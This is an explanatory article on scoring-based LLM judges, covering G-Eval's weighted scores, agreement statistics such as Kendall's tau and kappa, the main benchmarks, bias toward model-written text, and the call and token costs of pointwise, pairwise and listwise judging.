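# Scoring-based LLM judges: how they work, what they cost, and whether extra reasoning improves agreement with people

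## What a scoring judge is and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually written by another language model. A scoring-based, or pointwise, judge reads one text at a time and gives it a number, such as 4 out of 5 for coherence. Researchers use these judges to compare summarizers, chatbots and successive versions of one model because collecting human ratings takes time and money. A score is useful only if it matches the one people would give or, for questions with a right answer, reflects whether the text is correct. Developers have tried to make these scores more accurate by having the model do more work before it scores.

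### From word overlap to language models

Older automatic measures compare a candidate, the text being evaluated, with a reference written by a person. BLEU, from machine translation, computes how many of the candidate's word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from summarization, mainly measures how much of the reference the candidate recovers. Both take little compute, and anyone can recompute them.

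Suppose a news article reports that a storm closed a coastal railway on Monday and that trains will run again on Friday. The reference summary is "Monday's storm shut the coast line until Friday." Three candidates come in:

- A: "There was a storm. Trains will run on Friday. The railway closed on Monday."
- B: "A storm closed the seaside railway on Monday; trains return on Friday."
- C: "Friday shut until storm the line Monday's coast."

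C is gibberish, but it gets a perfect score on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, because it contains all eight words of the reference. Most readers would prefer B, which shares only three or four words with the reference. All three candidates score zero on ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words.

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, tested something close to candidate C on real data. They built a dialogue "response" out of the ten most common tokens in a dataset and used it as the reply to every conversation. It beat a trained model by 3.6 points on a word-overlap score. A conversation has many good next turns, but the reference contains only one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, raised a similar problem with open-ended questions to chatbots, most of which have no reference answer at all.

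Word-overlap measures agree with people in some cases. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared automatic measures with expert ratings and found that one ROUGE variant ranked summarization systems by factual consistency fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Another variant had a correlation of 0.07 on coherence. Results like those in *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) made the case for language models as judges. Its method prompts a model with a criterion and has it fill in a score. With GPT-4 as the judge, the average correlation with human ratings of individual summaries was 0.514, compared with 0.192 for ROUGE-1. UniEval, a smaller model built for evaluation, came close at 0.474, but an LLM judge takes its criterion in plain language and needs no reference, so a new task requires only a new prompt.

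### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

A pointwise judge gets the railway article and candidate A, and returns a 3 for coherence. It scores B and C in separate calls, giving B a 4 and C a 2, so its prompt never contains two candidates. A pairwise judge gets the article with A and B in the same prompt and answers that B is better or declares a tie. A listwise judge gets all three candidates at once and ranks them B, A, C.

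With pointwise scoring, new answers can be added later without rescoring the earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues warned that a judge that sees one answer at a time may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts can depend on the order in which the answers appear. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 in 2023 gave the same verdict after the positions were swapped only 65% of the time, so careful users run every pair in both orders.

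Comparing the pointwise scores of two answers gives a pairwise verdict, so researchers can test a scoring judge on data where people only said which of two answers they preferred.

### Where the number comes from

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a digit such as 3 is normally one token. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the temperature setting controls how one of them is chosen. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, at 1 it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and higher values flatten the probabilities so that unlikely tokens are chosen more often.

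The step that matters for a judge is the one where the model writes the score. Suppose that, at this step, the model assigns candidate A a probability of 25% for "2", 60% for "3" and 15% for "4". These probabilities are the score distribution. Its mode, the most probable score, is 3, and its mean is 0.25 × 2 + 0.60 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 = 2.9. Whether the mode or the mean is used as the score affects how often two candidates tie, and ties matter a good deal for the statistics.

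### Five summaries and six ways to measure agreement

Add two more summaries, D and E, and let people rate all five for coherence. The judge's scores appear twice, once as modes and once as means. (The numbers are invented.)

| Summary | Human rating | Judge, mode | Judge, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 3.2 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 2.9 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3.3 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4.2 |

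Pearson's *r* measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's rho is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so only the order matters. Tied candidates each get the average of the ranks they span.

Kendall's tau works by pairs. Five summaries make ten pairs. A pair is concordant if the judge and the people put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders; call the counts *C* and *D*. The simplest version, tau-a, is (*C* − *D*) divided by the number of pairs. With the modes, seven pairs are concordant, none is discordant, and three (those among E, A and D) are ties for the judge. That gives 0.70. The more usual tau-b makes an allowance for ties:

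$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

Here $T_h$ is the number of pairs tied only in the human ratings, and $T_m$ is the number tied only in the judge's scores. The result is 7/√(7 × 10), or 0.84. A third version excludes tied pairs and gives 1.00.

Cohen's kappa measures how often the judge and people give exactly the same score, corrected for chance. It equals the observed rate of matches minus the rate expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance rate. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher score to the text that people preferred. A tie commonly counts as half a point, as in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025).

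| Measure | Judge, mode | Judge, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's *r* | 0.894 | 0.898 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | does not apply |
| Preference accuracy | 85% | 90% |

Kappa is zero here because the judge and people match exactly on one summary in five, the rate expected by chance. Unweighted kappa counts a near miss the same as a large one, so it doesn't reflect that the judge is never off by more than a point. Mehri and Eskenazi chose correlation over kappa because, on an ordered scale, a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. (A weighted kappa that penalizes each miss by its squared distance gives 0.67 here.) But correlation doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores. Subtracting a full point from every judge score leaves *r*, rho and tau unchanged, which is a problem for anyone who publishes only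 texts that score 4 or more. Pearson's *r* is also sensitive to outliers, and one extreme point can lift it close to 1.

Tau-b falls when the judge's scores change from modes to means, while every other applicable measure in the table rises. The change breaks three ties and puts two of the three pairs in the right order, but tau-b penalizes a wrong order more than a tie. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect on SummEval, where whole-number scores from GPT-4 had the higher tau (0.446 against 0.418) and the lower rho (0.502 against 0.514). They attributed the higher tau to ties, not to better judging, which seems right.

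A tie is the correct answer when people gave two texts the same rating, but *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows that none of the established versions of tau gives credit for it. In the paper's example, people rate six items 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric reproduces all the ties but swaps the last two items, so it gets one pair in fifteen wrong. Another gives six different scores in rising order and gets six pairs wrong. Tau-b rates the two metrics about equal (0.78 and 0.77). Deutsch and colleagues propose plain accuracy over all pairs, with shared ties counted as correct, which gives them 0.93 and 0.60. They also point out that if a metric gives every candidate in a group the same score, the correlation for that group is undefined, and in practice the group drops out of the average. A judge can therefore look better if it gives the same score to every candidate in a hard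 group.

Preference data have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, scoring one answer at a time, agreed with human votes on first-turn answers 60% of the time when ties counted as a verdict. Excluding ties raised agreement to 85% but reduced the number of votes from 1,280 to 739.

Correlations can also be confusing because they are calculated at different levels. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, describe a dataset-level correlation, which pools every candidate for every source document, and a document-level correlation, which compares the candidates for each document and then averages over documents. Fabbri and colleagues used a third, the system level, where each summarizer first gets an average score over all articles. Averaging reduces noise, so system-level figures tend to be much higher. For ROUGE-2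 on consistency, Fabbri and colleagues report a tau of 0.59 between systems, while Liu and colleagues report 0.155 between summaries of the same article. Fabbri and colleagues also had eleven references per article, which may explain part of the gap. Labels can be inconsistent too. Chiang and Lee noticed that the caption of G-Eval's dialogue table names Spearman and Kendall, but its columns have the symbols for Pearson and Spearman.

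### The test sets and what they rest on

Two of the standard test sets contain human ratings, and they suit a scoring judge best. SummEval has 100 news articles with summaries from 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The Topical-Chat ratings, named after the conversations they draw on, come from Mehri and Eskenazi. They cover 60 dialogue contexts with six responses each, and three annotators rated every response on six qualities. Studies of LLM judges usually use four of these qualities, including naturalness and engagingness.

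To build MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and had 58 expert-level labelers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. Wang and colleagues computed accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons where the human votes were unanimous, leaving out those where people disagreed.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models, which supply a training signal by scoring a chatbot's answers. Each of its 2,985 items is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. In the chat sections, the label often reflects general quality, for instance when a strong model's answer is paired with a weak one's. The safety section mostly rewards a proper refusal. The reasoning section, almost half of the items, pairs correct solutions or code with faulty ones, so correctness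 can be checked. A single RewardBench score therefore combines general quality, proper refusal and correctness. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly sets one right answer among four, which lowers the guessing rate from 50% to 25%, and models scored about 20 points lower on it. Its factuality labels come from two language models that had to agree, so scores on that part measure agreement with a pair of LLM judges.

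*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on answers whose correctness can be checked. It contains 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, drawn from several answers that one model gave to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Since the same model wrote both answers, style gives few clues about which is correct. Many strong judges of 2024, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing, though this result is specific to that year's models. Because the benchmark doesn't measure people's taste, a judge may do well on it and still disagree with people about coherence.

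### What "extra reasoning" can mean

At least seven different things go by this name or something like it:

- Evaluation steps are instructions that the model writes once for each criterion; every candidate's prompt then carries the same list.
- A written explanation concerns the particular candidate, and the judge produces it either before the score (chain of thought in the ordinary sense) or after it.
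- Built-in reasoning is the long trace that a reasoning model has learned to produce before it answers, and that many such models can switch off.
- Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much such a model deliberates.
- Repeated scoring puts the same candidate to the same judge several times and combines the scores.
- A panel puts the candidate to several different models, as in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024).
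- Training to reason changes the judge itself, so that it has practised reasoning about candidates before anyone uses it.

The first two are easy to confuse because Liu and colleagues use "chain-of-thoughts" to mean G-Eval's evaluation steps. The three steps for coherence are to read the article and find its main points, compare the summary with them, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The model writes this list before it sees any summary, and the list stays the same for all 1,600 summaries. The prompt ends with a form marked for scores only, so the judge writes no reasoning about the summary it is scoring. One of the steps for rating engagingness in dialogue calls for a brief explanation, but the form at the end of that prompt leaves no room for one. Any result for G-Eval's "chain of thought" is therefore about the effect of more detailed instructions. Chiang and Lee test the fixed steps separately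 from prompts that ask the judge to analyse the candidate or explain its rating.

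## How G-Eval turns a language model into a scorer

Liu and colleagues presented G-Eval at the EMNLP conference on language processing in December 2023. It needs no training and consists of a prompt that describes the task and the criterion, a list of evaluation steps that the model writes from that description, and a formula that turns the model's output into a score.

### From a criterion to a form

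Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a football story. The article reports that Paul Merson has resumed a row with Andros Townsend, a Tottenham midfielder who came on for the last seven minutes of a 0-0 draw with Burnley. The summary has Merson coming on instead. To rate this summary for coherence, the judge gets a prompt in five parts:

1. The task introduction explains that the model will get one summary of a news article and must rate it on one metric. It also includes a request to keep the document open while reviewing, which looks like a leftover from instructions for human annotators.
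2. The criterion is coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5. A coherent summary is well organized and builds from sentence to sentence, while a poor one is "a heap of related information".
3. The evaluation steps are the three instructions for reading, comparing and scoring.
4. The article and the summary follow.
5. The form has a heading that calls for scores only, then the word "Coherence:" and a blank.

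The model writes the third part itself. It gets the introduction and the criterion, followed by the line "Evaluation Steps:", and continues with a numbered list. G-Eval generates the steps this way because some criteria need fuller instructions than a definition, and writing them by hand for each task takes time.

A person needs to check the steps, though. In the second step for coherence, the model checks whether the summary covers the article's main points and presents them in a clear and logical order. Only the order is part of coherence as the criterion defines it. Coverage is closer to relevance, which SummEval rates separately. The third step in the paper's overview diagram also mistakenly gives the scale as 1 to 10, with 5 as the highest score, while the full prompt in the appendix gives it as 1 to 5.

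The prompt ends with "Coherence:", so the natural continuation is a digit. The judge scores each SummEval summary four times because each prompt covers one criterion. The confusion of Merson with Townsend falls mainly under the consistency prompt, which concerns facts.

### The weighted score

The simplest method would be to take the digit that the model writes. Liu and colleagues found two problems with this. On some tasks one digit, often the 3 on a five-point scale, dominates the scores, so they vary little and correlate poorly with human ratings. And models usually answer in whole numbers even when the prompt explicitly calls for decimals, so many texts tie. G-Eval therefore uses the probability of each possible score:

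$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores the prompt allows, and $p(s_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to each. The result is the mean of the score distribution. In the paper's illustration, the Merson summary gets 2.59. The table gives invented probabilities that produce this number. It also includes a second summary, which correctly has Townsend coming on.

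| Summary | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merson comes on | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 3 | 2.59 |
| Townsend comes on | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.23 |

For the first summary, the sum is 0.05 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.46 × 3 + 0.09 × 4 = 2.59. If the score were the judge's most probable digit, both summaries would get a 3. Weighting separates them because 2 was almost as probable as 3 for the first summary, while the second had more probability above 3 than below it. Whether people see the same difference has to be tested, and later studies have directly compared the weighted mean with the most probable digit.

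The mean also loses information. A probability of 0.47 on "1" and 0.53 on "4" gives the same mean of 2.59, even though the probability is split between the scores for a very bad summary and a good one.

The probabilities of the digits rarely add up to exactly 1, since the model could also continue with a word or a line break. Suppose only 92% of the probability falls on digits, in the same proportions as for the Merson summary. The plain sum is then 0.92 × 2.59, or 2.38, so the summary loses a fifth of a point for reasons unrelated to coherence. Dividing by 0.92 restores 2.59. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes this division, which the original leaves implicit.

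### Why GPT-4 had to answer twenty times

For GPT-3.5, Liu and colleagues could read the probabilities from the model's output. OpenAI's interface did not provide GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so they estimated them by running each prompt 20 times and counting how often each score came up. If the Merson summary got one 1, eight 2s, nine 3s and two 4s, its score would be 52/20, or 2.60.

The sampling settings matter here. The temperature was 1, and they also set top-p, an option that cuts off the least probable tokens, to 1, which switches it off. At temperature 0 the 20 answers would be practically identical and the average would fall back to the mode. Chiang and Lee ran G-Eval's coherence prompt on ChatGPT and got a Pearson correlation with human ratings of 0.450 at temperature 1 and 0.356 at 0.3. (They drew 20 answers per summary in the first case and only five in the second, so the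 comparison isn't entirely clean, although they report that results changed little beyond five.)

Apart from their cost, 20 answers give only a rough estimate. Their average can only change in steps of 0.05. With the probabilities in the table, a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.72, so the average of 20 has a standard error of 0.72/√20, or about 0.16. Two summaries whose true means differ by 0.1 will often be ranked in the wrong order.

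### GPTScore and the probability of the text itself

A rival method from early 2023 also uses the probabilities of a language model, but in a different place. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, have the model write no rating at all. Their prompt for fluency is an instruction to generate a fluent and grammatical summary of a text, followed by the text. The score depends on how probable the candidate's own words are as a continuation:

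$$\text{GPTScore}(h) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, T(d, a, S))$$

The candidate $h$ has $m$ tokens, and $h_{<t}$ is the tokens before token $t$. The prompt $T$ combines the task description $d$, the definition of the criterion $a$ and the source text $S$. The weights $w_t$ are all equal, so the score is the average log-probability of the tokens, and scores closer to zero are better. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is (−0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30)/3, or −1.53.

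GPTScore assumes that a model, given the right instruction, assigns a higher probability to good text than to bad text. This works only up to a point, because an accurate summary with an unusual word in it scores lower than a bland one. The criterion also affects the score only by changing the probabilities of the candidate's existing words. In most of the settings that Fu and colleagues tried, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback did worse than an earlier version, even though such tuning makes models better at following instructions. In G-Eval, the model reads the candidate and then generates a score, so the criterion applies directly to the score.

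### Results from 2023

These are the Spearman correlations with human ratings on SummEval in the May 2023 preprint. They compare summaries of the same article.

| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| GPTScore | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
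| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

G-Eval with GPT-4 had the highest correlation on every criterion, but most of its lead over UniEval came from relevance, and the lead was tiny on coherence and fluency. With GPT-3.5, G-Eval did worse than UniEval and, on average, slightly worse than GPTScore using the same model. So these results don't show that filling in a form works better than GPTScore's approach when both use the same model. The form was more practical because it worked with GPT-4, which didn't provide the token probabilities that GPTScore needs.

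On the 360 dialogue responses of Topical-Chat, G-Eval did about equally well with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. If the table's columns are read by their symbols, its average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.588 with GPT-4 and 0.585 with GPT-3.5, compared with 0.417 for UniEval. GPT-3.5 was ahead of GPT-4 on engagingness and groundedness (whether the response uses the facts supplied). UniEval was close behind on Pearson's *r*, with 0.552 against 0.575 for G-Eval with GPT-4.

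The third test set, QAGS, covers hallucinations, which are statements in a summary that the source does not support. Its summaries come from two news collections, CNN/DailyMail, where summaries stay close to the article's wording, and XSum, where they reword it more freely. Here Liu and colleagues replaced the five-point form with a question about whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency. G-Eval's average Spearman correlation was 0.611 when it used GPT-4 and 0.461 when it used GPT-3.5, compared with 0.575 for UniEval. The correlation for BARTScore, an older measure that also relies on the probability of the text, fell from 0.680 on CNN/DailyMail to 0.159 on XSum, while G-Eval with GPT-4 fell from 0.685 to 0.537. BARTScore had the higher Pearson correlation on CNN/DailyMail, however, at 0.735 against 0.631.

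### What the steps and the weighting added

Liu and colleagues removed one component at a time and reran GPT-4 on SummEval. The average Spearman correlation fell from the reported 0.514 for the full method to 0.500 without the evaluation steps and 0.502 without the probability weighting.

The printed 0.514 seems to be a mistake, however, because the four correlations in that row average 0.523. The averages for the two reduced versions do match their rows. With the corrected figure, the losses are 0.023 and 0.021, still small next to the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Most of G-Eval's agreement with people came from the model, since GPT-4 already reached 0.479 when it was only asked to score the summary from 1 to 5 on each criterion.

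The fluency figures are the weakest part of this evidence. Chiang and Lee could not reproduce the reported correlations even with G-Eval's own code and released GPT-4 responses. For fluency, they calculated a Kendall's tau of 0.457 instead of the preprint's 0.378. They also found that the released fluency prompt used a different definition of fluency from the one SummEval's raters had, and a scale of 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 5. The released fluency responses came from a prompt without evaluation steps, unlike those for the other three criteria.

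The steps appear to help most on fluency, with 0.455 with them against 0.403 without. On the other three criteria, the full method averages 0.545, compared with 0.532 without the steps and 0.524 without the weighting. The steps add about 0.014 there and the weighting about 0.021. The paper has no significance test for either difference, and later re-tests of the steps gave mixed results.

Weighting helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its average Spearman correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 and its correlation for coherence from 0.359 to 0.440.

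Weighting lowered GPT-4's Kendall's tau because it broke ties, which can lower tau even when the judge breaks more of them correctly than not. Suppose people rank the 16 summaries of an article without ties, which makes 120 pairs. With whole-number scores, the judge puts 60 pairs in the right order and 20 in the wrong order, and ties the other 40. Tau-b is (60 − 20)/√(80 × 120), or 0.408. Weighting then breaks all 40 ties, 24 of them correctly, which is better than chance, but tau-b falls to (84 − 36)/120, or 0.400. In this example, the judge has to get more than about 61% of the broken ties right before tau-b improves.

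This many ties is realistic. Deutsch and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave the same score to both machine translations in 47% to 70% of pairs, depending on the languages. Measures trained to output decimals tied at most 1.3% of pairs. Deutsch and colleagues also raised the tau-b of one such measure by a large margin by sorting its scores into a few buckets, partly because groups whose scores are all identical then drop out of the average.

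### A test for bias toward model-written text

A language model that scores the output of language models may favour text like its own. Liu and colleagues tested this with news summaries from an earlier study, in which annotators had compared high-quality summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5. They grouped the pairs by whether the annotators had preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's, or rated the two equally good. G-Eval with GPT-4 then scored each summary individually.

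GPT-3.5's summaries got a higher average score than the human-written ones in all three groups, including the one where people preferred the human summaries. The scores did partly reflect quality, since human-written summaries scored higher where people had preferred them than where they had not. All the averages lie between 3.75 and 4, so the gaps are less than a quarter of a point, but that is enough to reverse a ranking.

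Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that good summaries are hard to tell apart. Annotators in the earlier study agreed only slightly more than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The other is that the judge may score summaries by the same criteria that a similar model used to write them.

Low agreement can explain why the judge's results were similar across the three groups, but not why it scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher in every group. Random errors would favour the human-written summaries about as often. Shared criteria for quality between the judge and GPT-3.5 would fit the pattern better, but the experiment didn't test this explanation, because both models came from OpenAI. Summaries from unrelated models would have helped to show whether the judge favours OpenAI's style or machine-written text in general. It's also possible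 that GPT-3.5's summaries were slightly better in ways the annotators missed.

Liu and colleagues call the test preliminary. They worry mainly that a model trained with G-Eval's scores could drift toward what the judge scores highly and away from what people want.

Later work has found similar patterns. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reviews studies in which LLM judges often favoured other language models' output over human writing, and studies in which they favoured their own output over other models'. A judge can have the second bias without the first. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and an LLM judge scored stories by human and machine authors without knowing who had written them. People's scores differed significantly only on authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the machine-written stories. The LLM judge gave every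 machine-written story a perfect score on several qualities, including originality and creativity, so those scores couldn't distinguish one model's stories from another's.

### G-Eval in 2025 and 2026

Developers now mostly use G-Eval through a software library. DeepEval, a library for testing applications built on language models, runs more than 10 million G-Eval metrics a day, according to its documentation. Users supply either a criterion, from which the judge writes evaluation steps, or the steps themselves. The documentation recommends supplying the steps, because otherwise the judge writes new ones on every run and the scores vary. DeepEval also returns a written reason with each score, and it can score whole conversations or the full record of an agent's actions. The most common use is to check an answer against an expected one, although G-Eval was designed to work without a reference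 text.

Researchers have adapted the method. *LuxInstruct* (2025), a dataset for training models in Luxembourgish, used DeepEval's version with judges from three companies to score clarity, relevance, fluency and coherence. *STELLAR-E* (2026), a system for generating test data, changed the scale to 1–10 and set the temperature to 0. It also scored each criterion in a separate call so that one score would not influence the next, though G-Eval's published prompts already handled one criterion at a time.

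Longer instructions don't always help in these adaptations. *EvalSense* (2026) compared brief and detailed G-Eval prompts on summaries of dialogues. Its test used altered texts and no human ratings. The two prompts scored nearly the same with Gemma 3 27B as the judge (0.998 and 0.999), but the brief prompt scored higher with Qwen3 14B (0.967 against 0.924).

The weighted score is now used in alignment research as well as summarization. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) applies it to SummEval almost as Liu and colleagues did, with SummEval's own definitions as the criteria and the median of the three expert ratings as the target. Alignment researchers use it on a 0–100 scale. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o scores how safe and helpful a model's responses are, and a response with a 60%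 probability of "30" and a 40% probability of "40" gets 34. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reads the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4.1 and treats a score as missing if less than a quarter of the probability falls on numbers. This guards against averages based on a few improbable numbers, but 20 tokens can't cover all 101 possible scores.

The weighting no longer works with some judge models. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it as an optional step that depends on access to token probabilities. Opik, Comet's evaluation tool, requests the top 20 probabilities and computes a weighted average on a scale of 0 to 10. But its default judge is GPT-5-nano, and its documentation warns that newer models in the GPT-5 family may not provide these probabilities.

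## How cost grows with candidates, criteria and reasoning

Liu and colleagues estimated weighted scores by having GPT-4 answer each prompt repeatedly, which multiplies the number of answers needed. Rating SummEval's 1,600 summaries on four criteria, with 20 answers per prompt, takes 128,000 answers. The cost depends on the number of calls and the tokens in each call.

### Counting the calls

Scoring *N* candidates one at a time on *K* criteria, with *S* repetitions, takes

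$$\text{calls} = N \times K \times S$$

Comparing every candidate with every other takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 calls per criterion and repetition. Each candidate can meet *N* − 1 others, and halving the product avoids counting A against B and B against A as two pairs. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number again. These are the counts for one criterion and one repetition:

| Format | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | Adding one more to 100 |
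|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| All pairs, one order | 45 | 4,950 | 100 |
| All pairs, both orders | 90 | 9,900 | 200 |
| One listwise call | 1 | 1 | 1 (the whole list again) |

Going from 10 candidates to 100 multiplies the number of pointwise calls by 10 and the number of pairs by 110. Having the judge score both texts in a pair, instead of choosing between them, doesn't reduce the number of pairs. Wang and colleagues tested this format and still had to run each pair in both orders.

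*N* includes only the candidates that compete with each other. SummEval has 16 summaries for each of 100 articles, and only summaries of the same article need comparing, so there are 120 pairs per article. With four criteria, judging every pair in both orders takes 96,000 calls, while pointwise scoring takes 6,400. Adding a 17th summarizer takes another 400 pointwise calls or 12,800 pairwise ones. With listwise ranking, the judge has to rank all 400 lists again, and the added summary may change the order of the old ones.

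### Comparing without running every pair

A common shortcut is to compare every candidate with one fixed baseline, such as an older model's answers. This takes *N* calls, or 2*N* if each pair is judged in both orders, and gives each system a win rate against the baseline. Two systems that each beat the baseline on 90% of prompts look equal, even if one would usually win a direct comparison. A baseline that is far too weak or too strong wastes most of the calls, because nearly every verdict is the same. Replacing the baseline also means the old win rates can't be compared with the new ones.

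Sorting takes about *N* log₂ *N* comparisons, or about 664 for 100 candidates. Merge sort, for example, orders small groups and then merges them into larger ones by repeatedly comparing the best remaining candidate of each group. It takes about log₂ *N* rounds of merging, each with at most *N* comparisons. Inserting a new candidate into a sorted list of 100 takes only about seven comparisons. Sorting saves calls by inferring some results. If A beats B and B beats C, it can place A above C without comparing them. But a judge may not be that consistent, and one wrong verdict can put a candidate many places from where it belongs. Sorting also doesn't measure the distance between candidates, so a near tie for first place looks the same as a clear win.

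Developers can also run a random sample of the pairs and fit a statistical model to the verdicts. The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate a strength *s* and sets the probability that candidate *i* beats candidate *j* to

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

If each of 100 candidates takes part in ten comparisons, the sample has 500 pairs. Unlike sorting, this method estimates how far apart the candidates are, and no single verdict affects the result much. Its weakness is precision, because any two candidates have only about a 10% chance of being compared directly. The order of two close candidates will usually depend on how each did against others.

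A single listwise call costs the least because the judge processes the article and instructions only once. With many long candidates, though, the prompt may exceed the model's context window or become too long for it to process reliably. Position bias is also harder to correct. Two candidates have only two possible orders, but 16 have about 21 trillion, so a developer can only try a few shuffles and average the ranks.

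### The price of one call

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes:

$$\text{cost} = t_{\text{input}} \times p_{\text{input}} + (t_{\text{reasoning}} + t_{\text{answer}}) \times p_{\text{output}}$$

Here *t* is a number of tokens and *p* a price per token. Reasoning counts as output even if the developer never sees it, and Google labels its output price as "including thinking tokens". Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, notes that the output count in OpenAI's usage reports already includes reasoning tokens, while Google lists them separately for its Gemini models. Adding them to OpenAI's count would count them twice.

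Take the 6,400 pointwise calls for SummEval. Suppose that each prompt has 1,000 tokens: 300 for the task, criterion and evaluation steps, 600 for the article and 100 for the summary. The judge writes an answer of 50 tokens, either directly or after 500 tokens of reasoning. (These are round numbers, but Frohn's judge calls averaged about 1,030 input tokens, some 50 answer tokens and up to 716 reasoning tokens.)

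GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. One call therefore costs 0.25 cents (0.2 for the input and 0.05 for the answer), and the run costs $16. Reasoning adds 0.5 cents per call, which triples the cost of the run to $48. The table repeats the calculation with other list prices from late 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google's price list. All amounts are in US dollars, and list prices are per million tokens.

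| Judge | Input price | Output price | Run without reasoning | Run with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 3.75 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | 32 | 96 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | 64 | 192 |

The choice of model affects cost much more than reasoning does. The most expensive judges here cost 80 times as much as the cheapest, so a small judge that reasons is still far cheaper than a large one that doesn't. The comparison is approximate because models split text into tokens differently and reason at different lengths. Google's prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on January 1, 2027.

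Some models don't let developers turn reasoning off or reduce it to a minimum. Gemini 4 models don't support the minimal thinking level, according to Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, so their lowest setting is "low". A written explanation of 500 tokens costs as much as 500 tokens of built-in reasoning. Developers can cap the output, but in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* the cap covers reasoning and answer together, so a judge that uses up the cap on reasoning never gives a score.

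At the same prices, comparing all pairs in both orders with GPT-6.2 Sol costs about 259 dollars without reasoning and 739 dollars with it. Each pairwise prompt has 1,100 tokens because it contains a second summary. Without reasoning, listwise ranking costs 2.20 dollars, and adding a 17th summarizer costs 1 dollar pointwise and about 35 dollars pairwise.

### When the input dominates and when reasoning does

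For every model in the table, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Output therefore makes up more than half of the bill once the reasoning and answer together are longer than a fifth of the prompt. For the SummEval prompt, that threshold is 200 tokens, which a reasoning judge easily exceeds.

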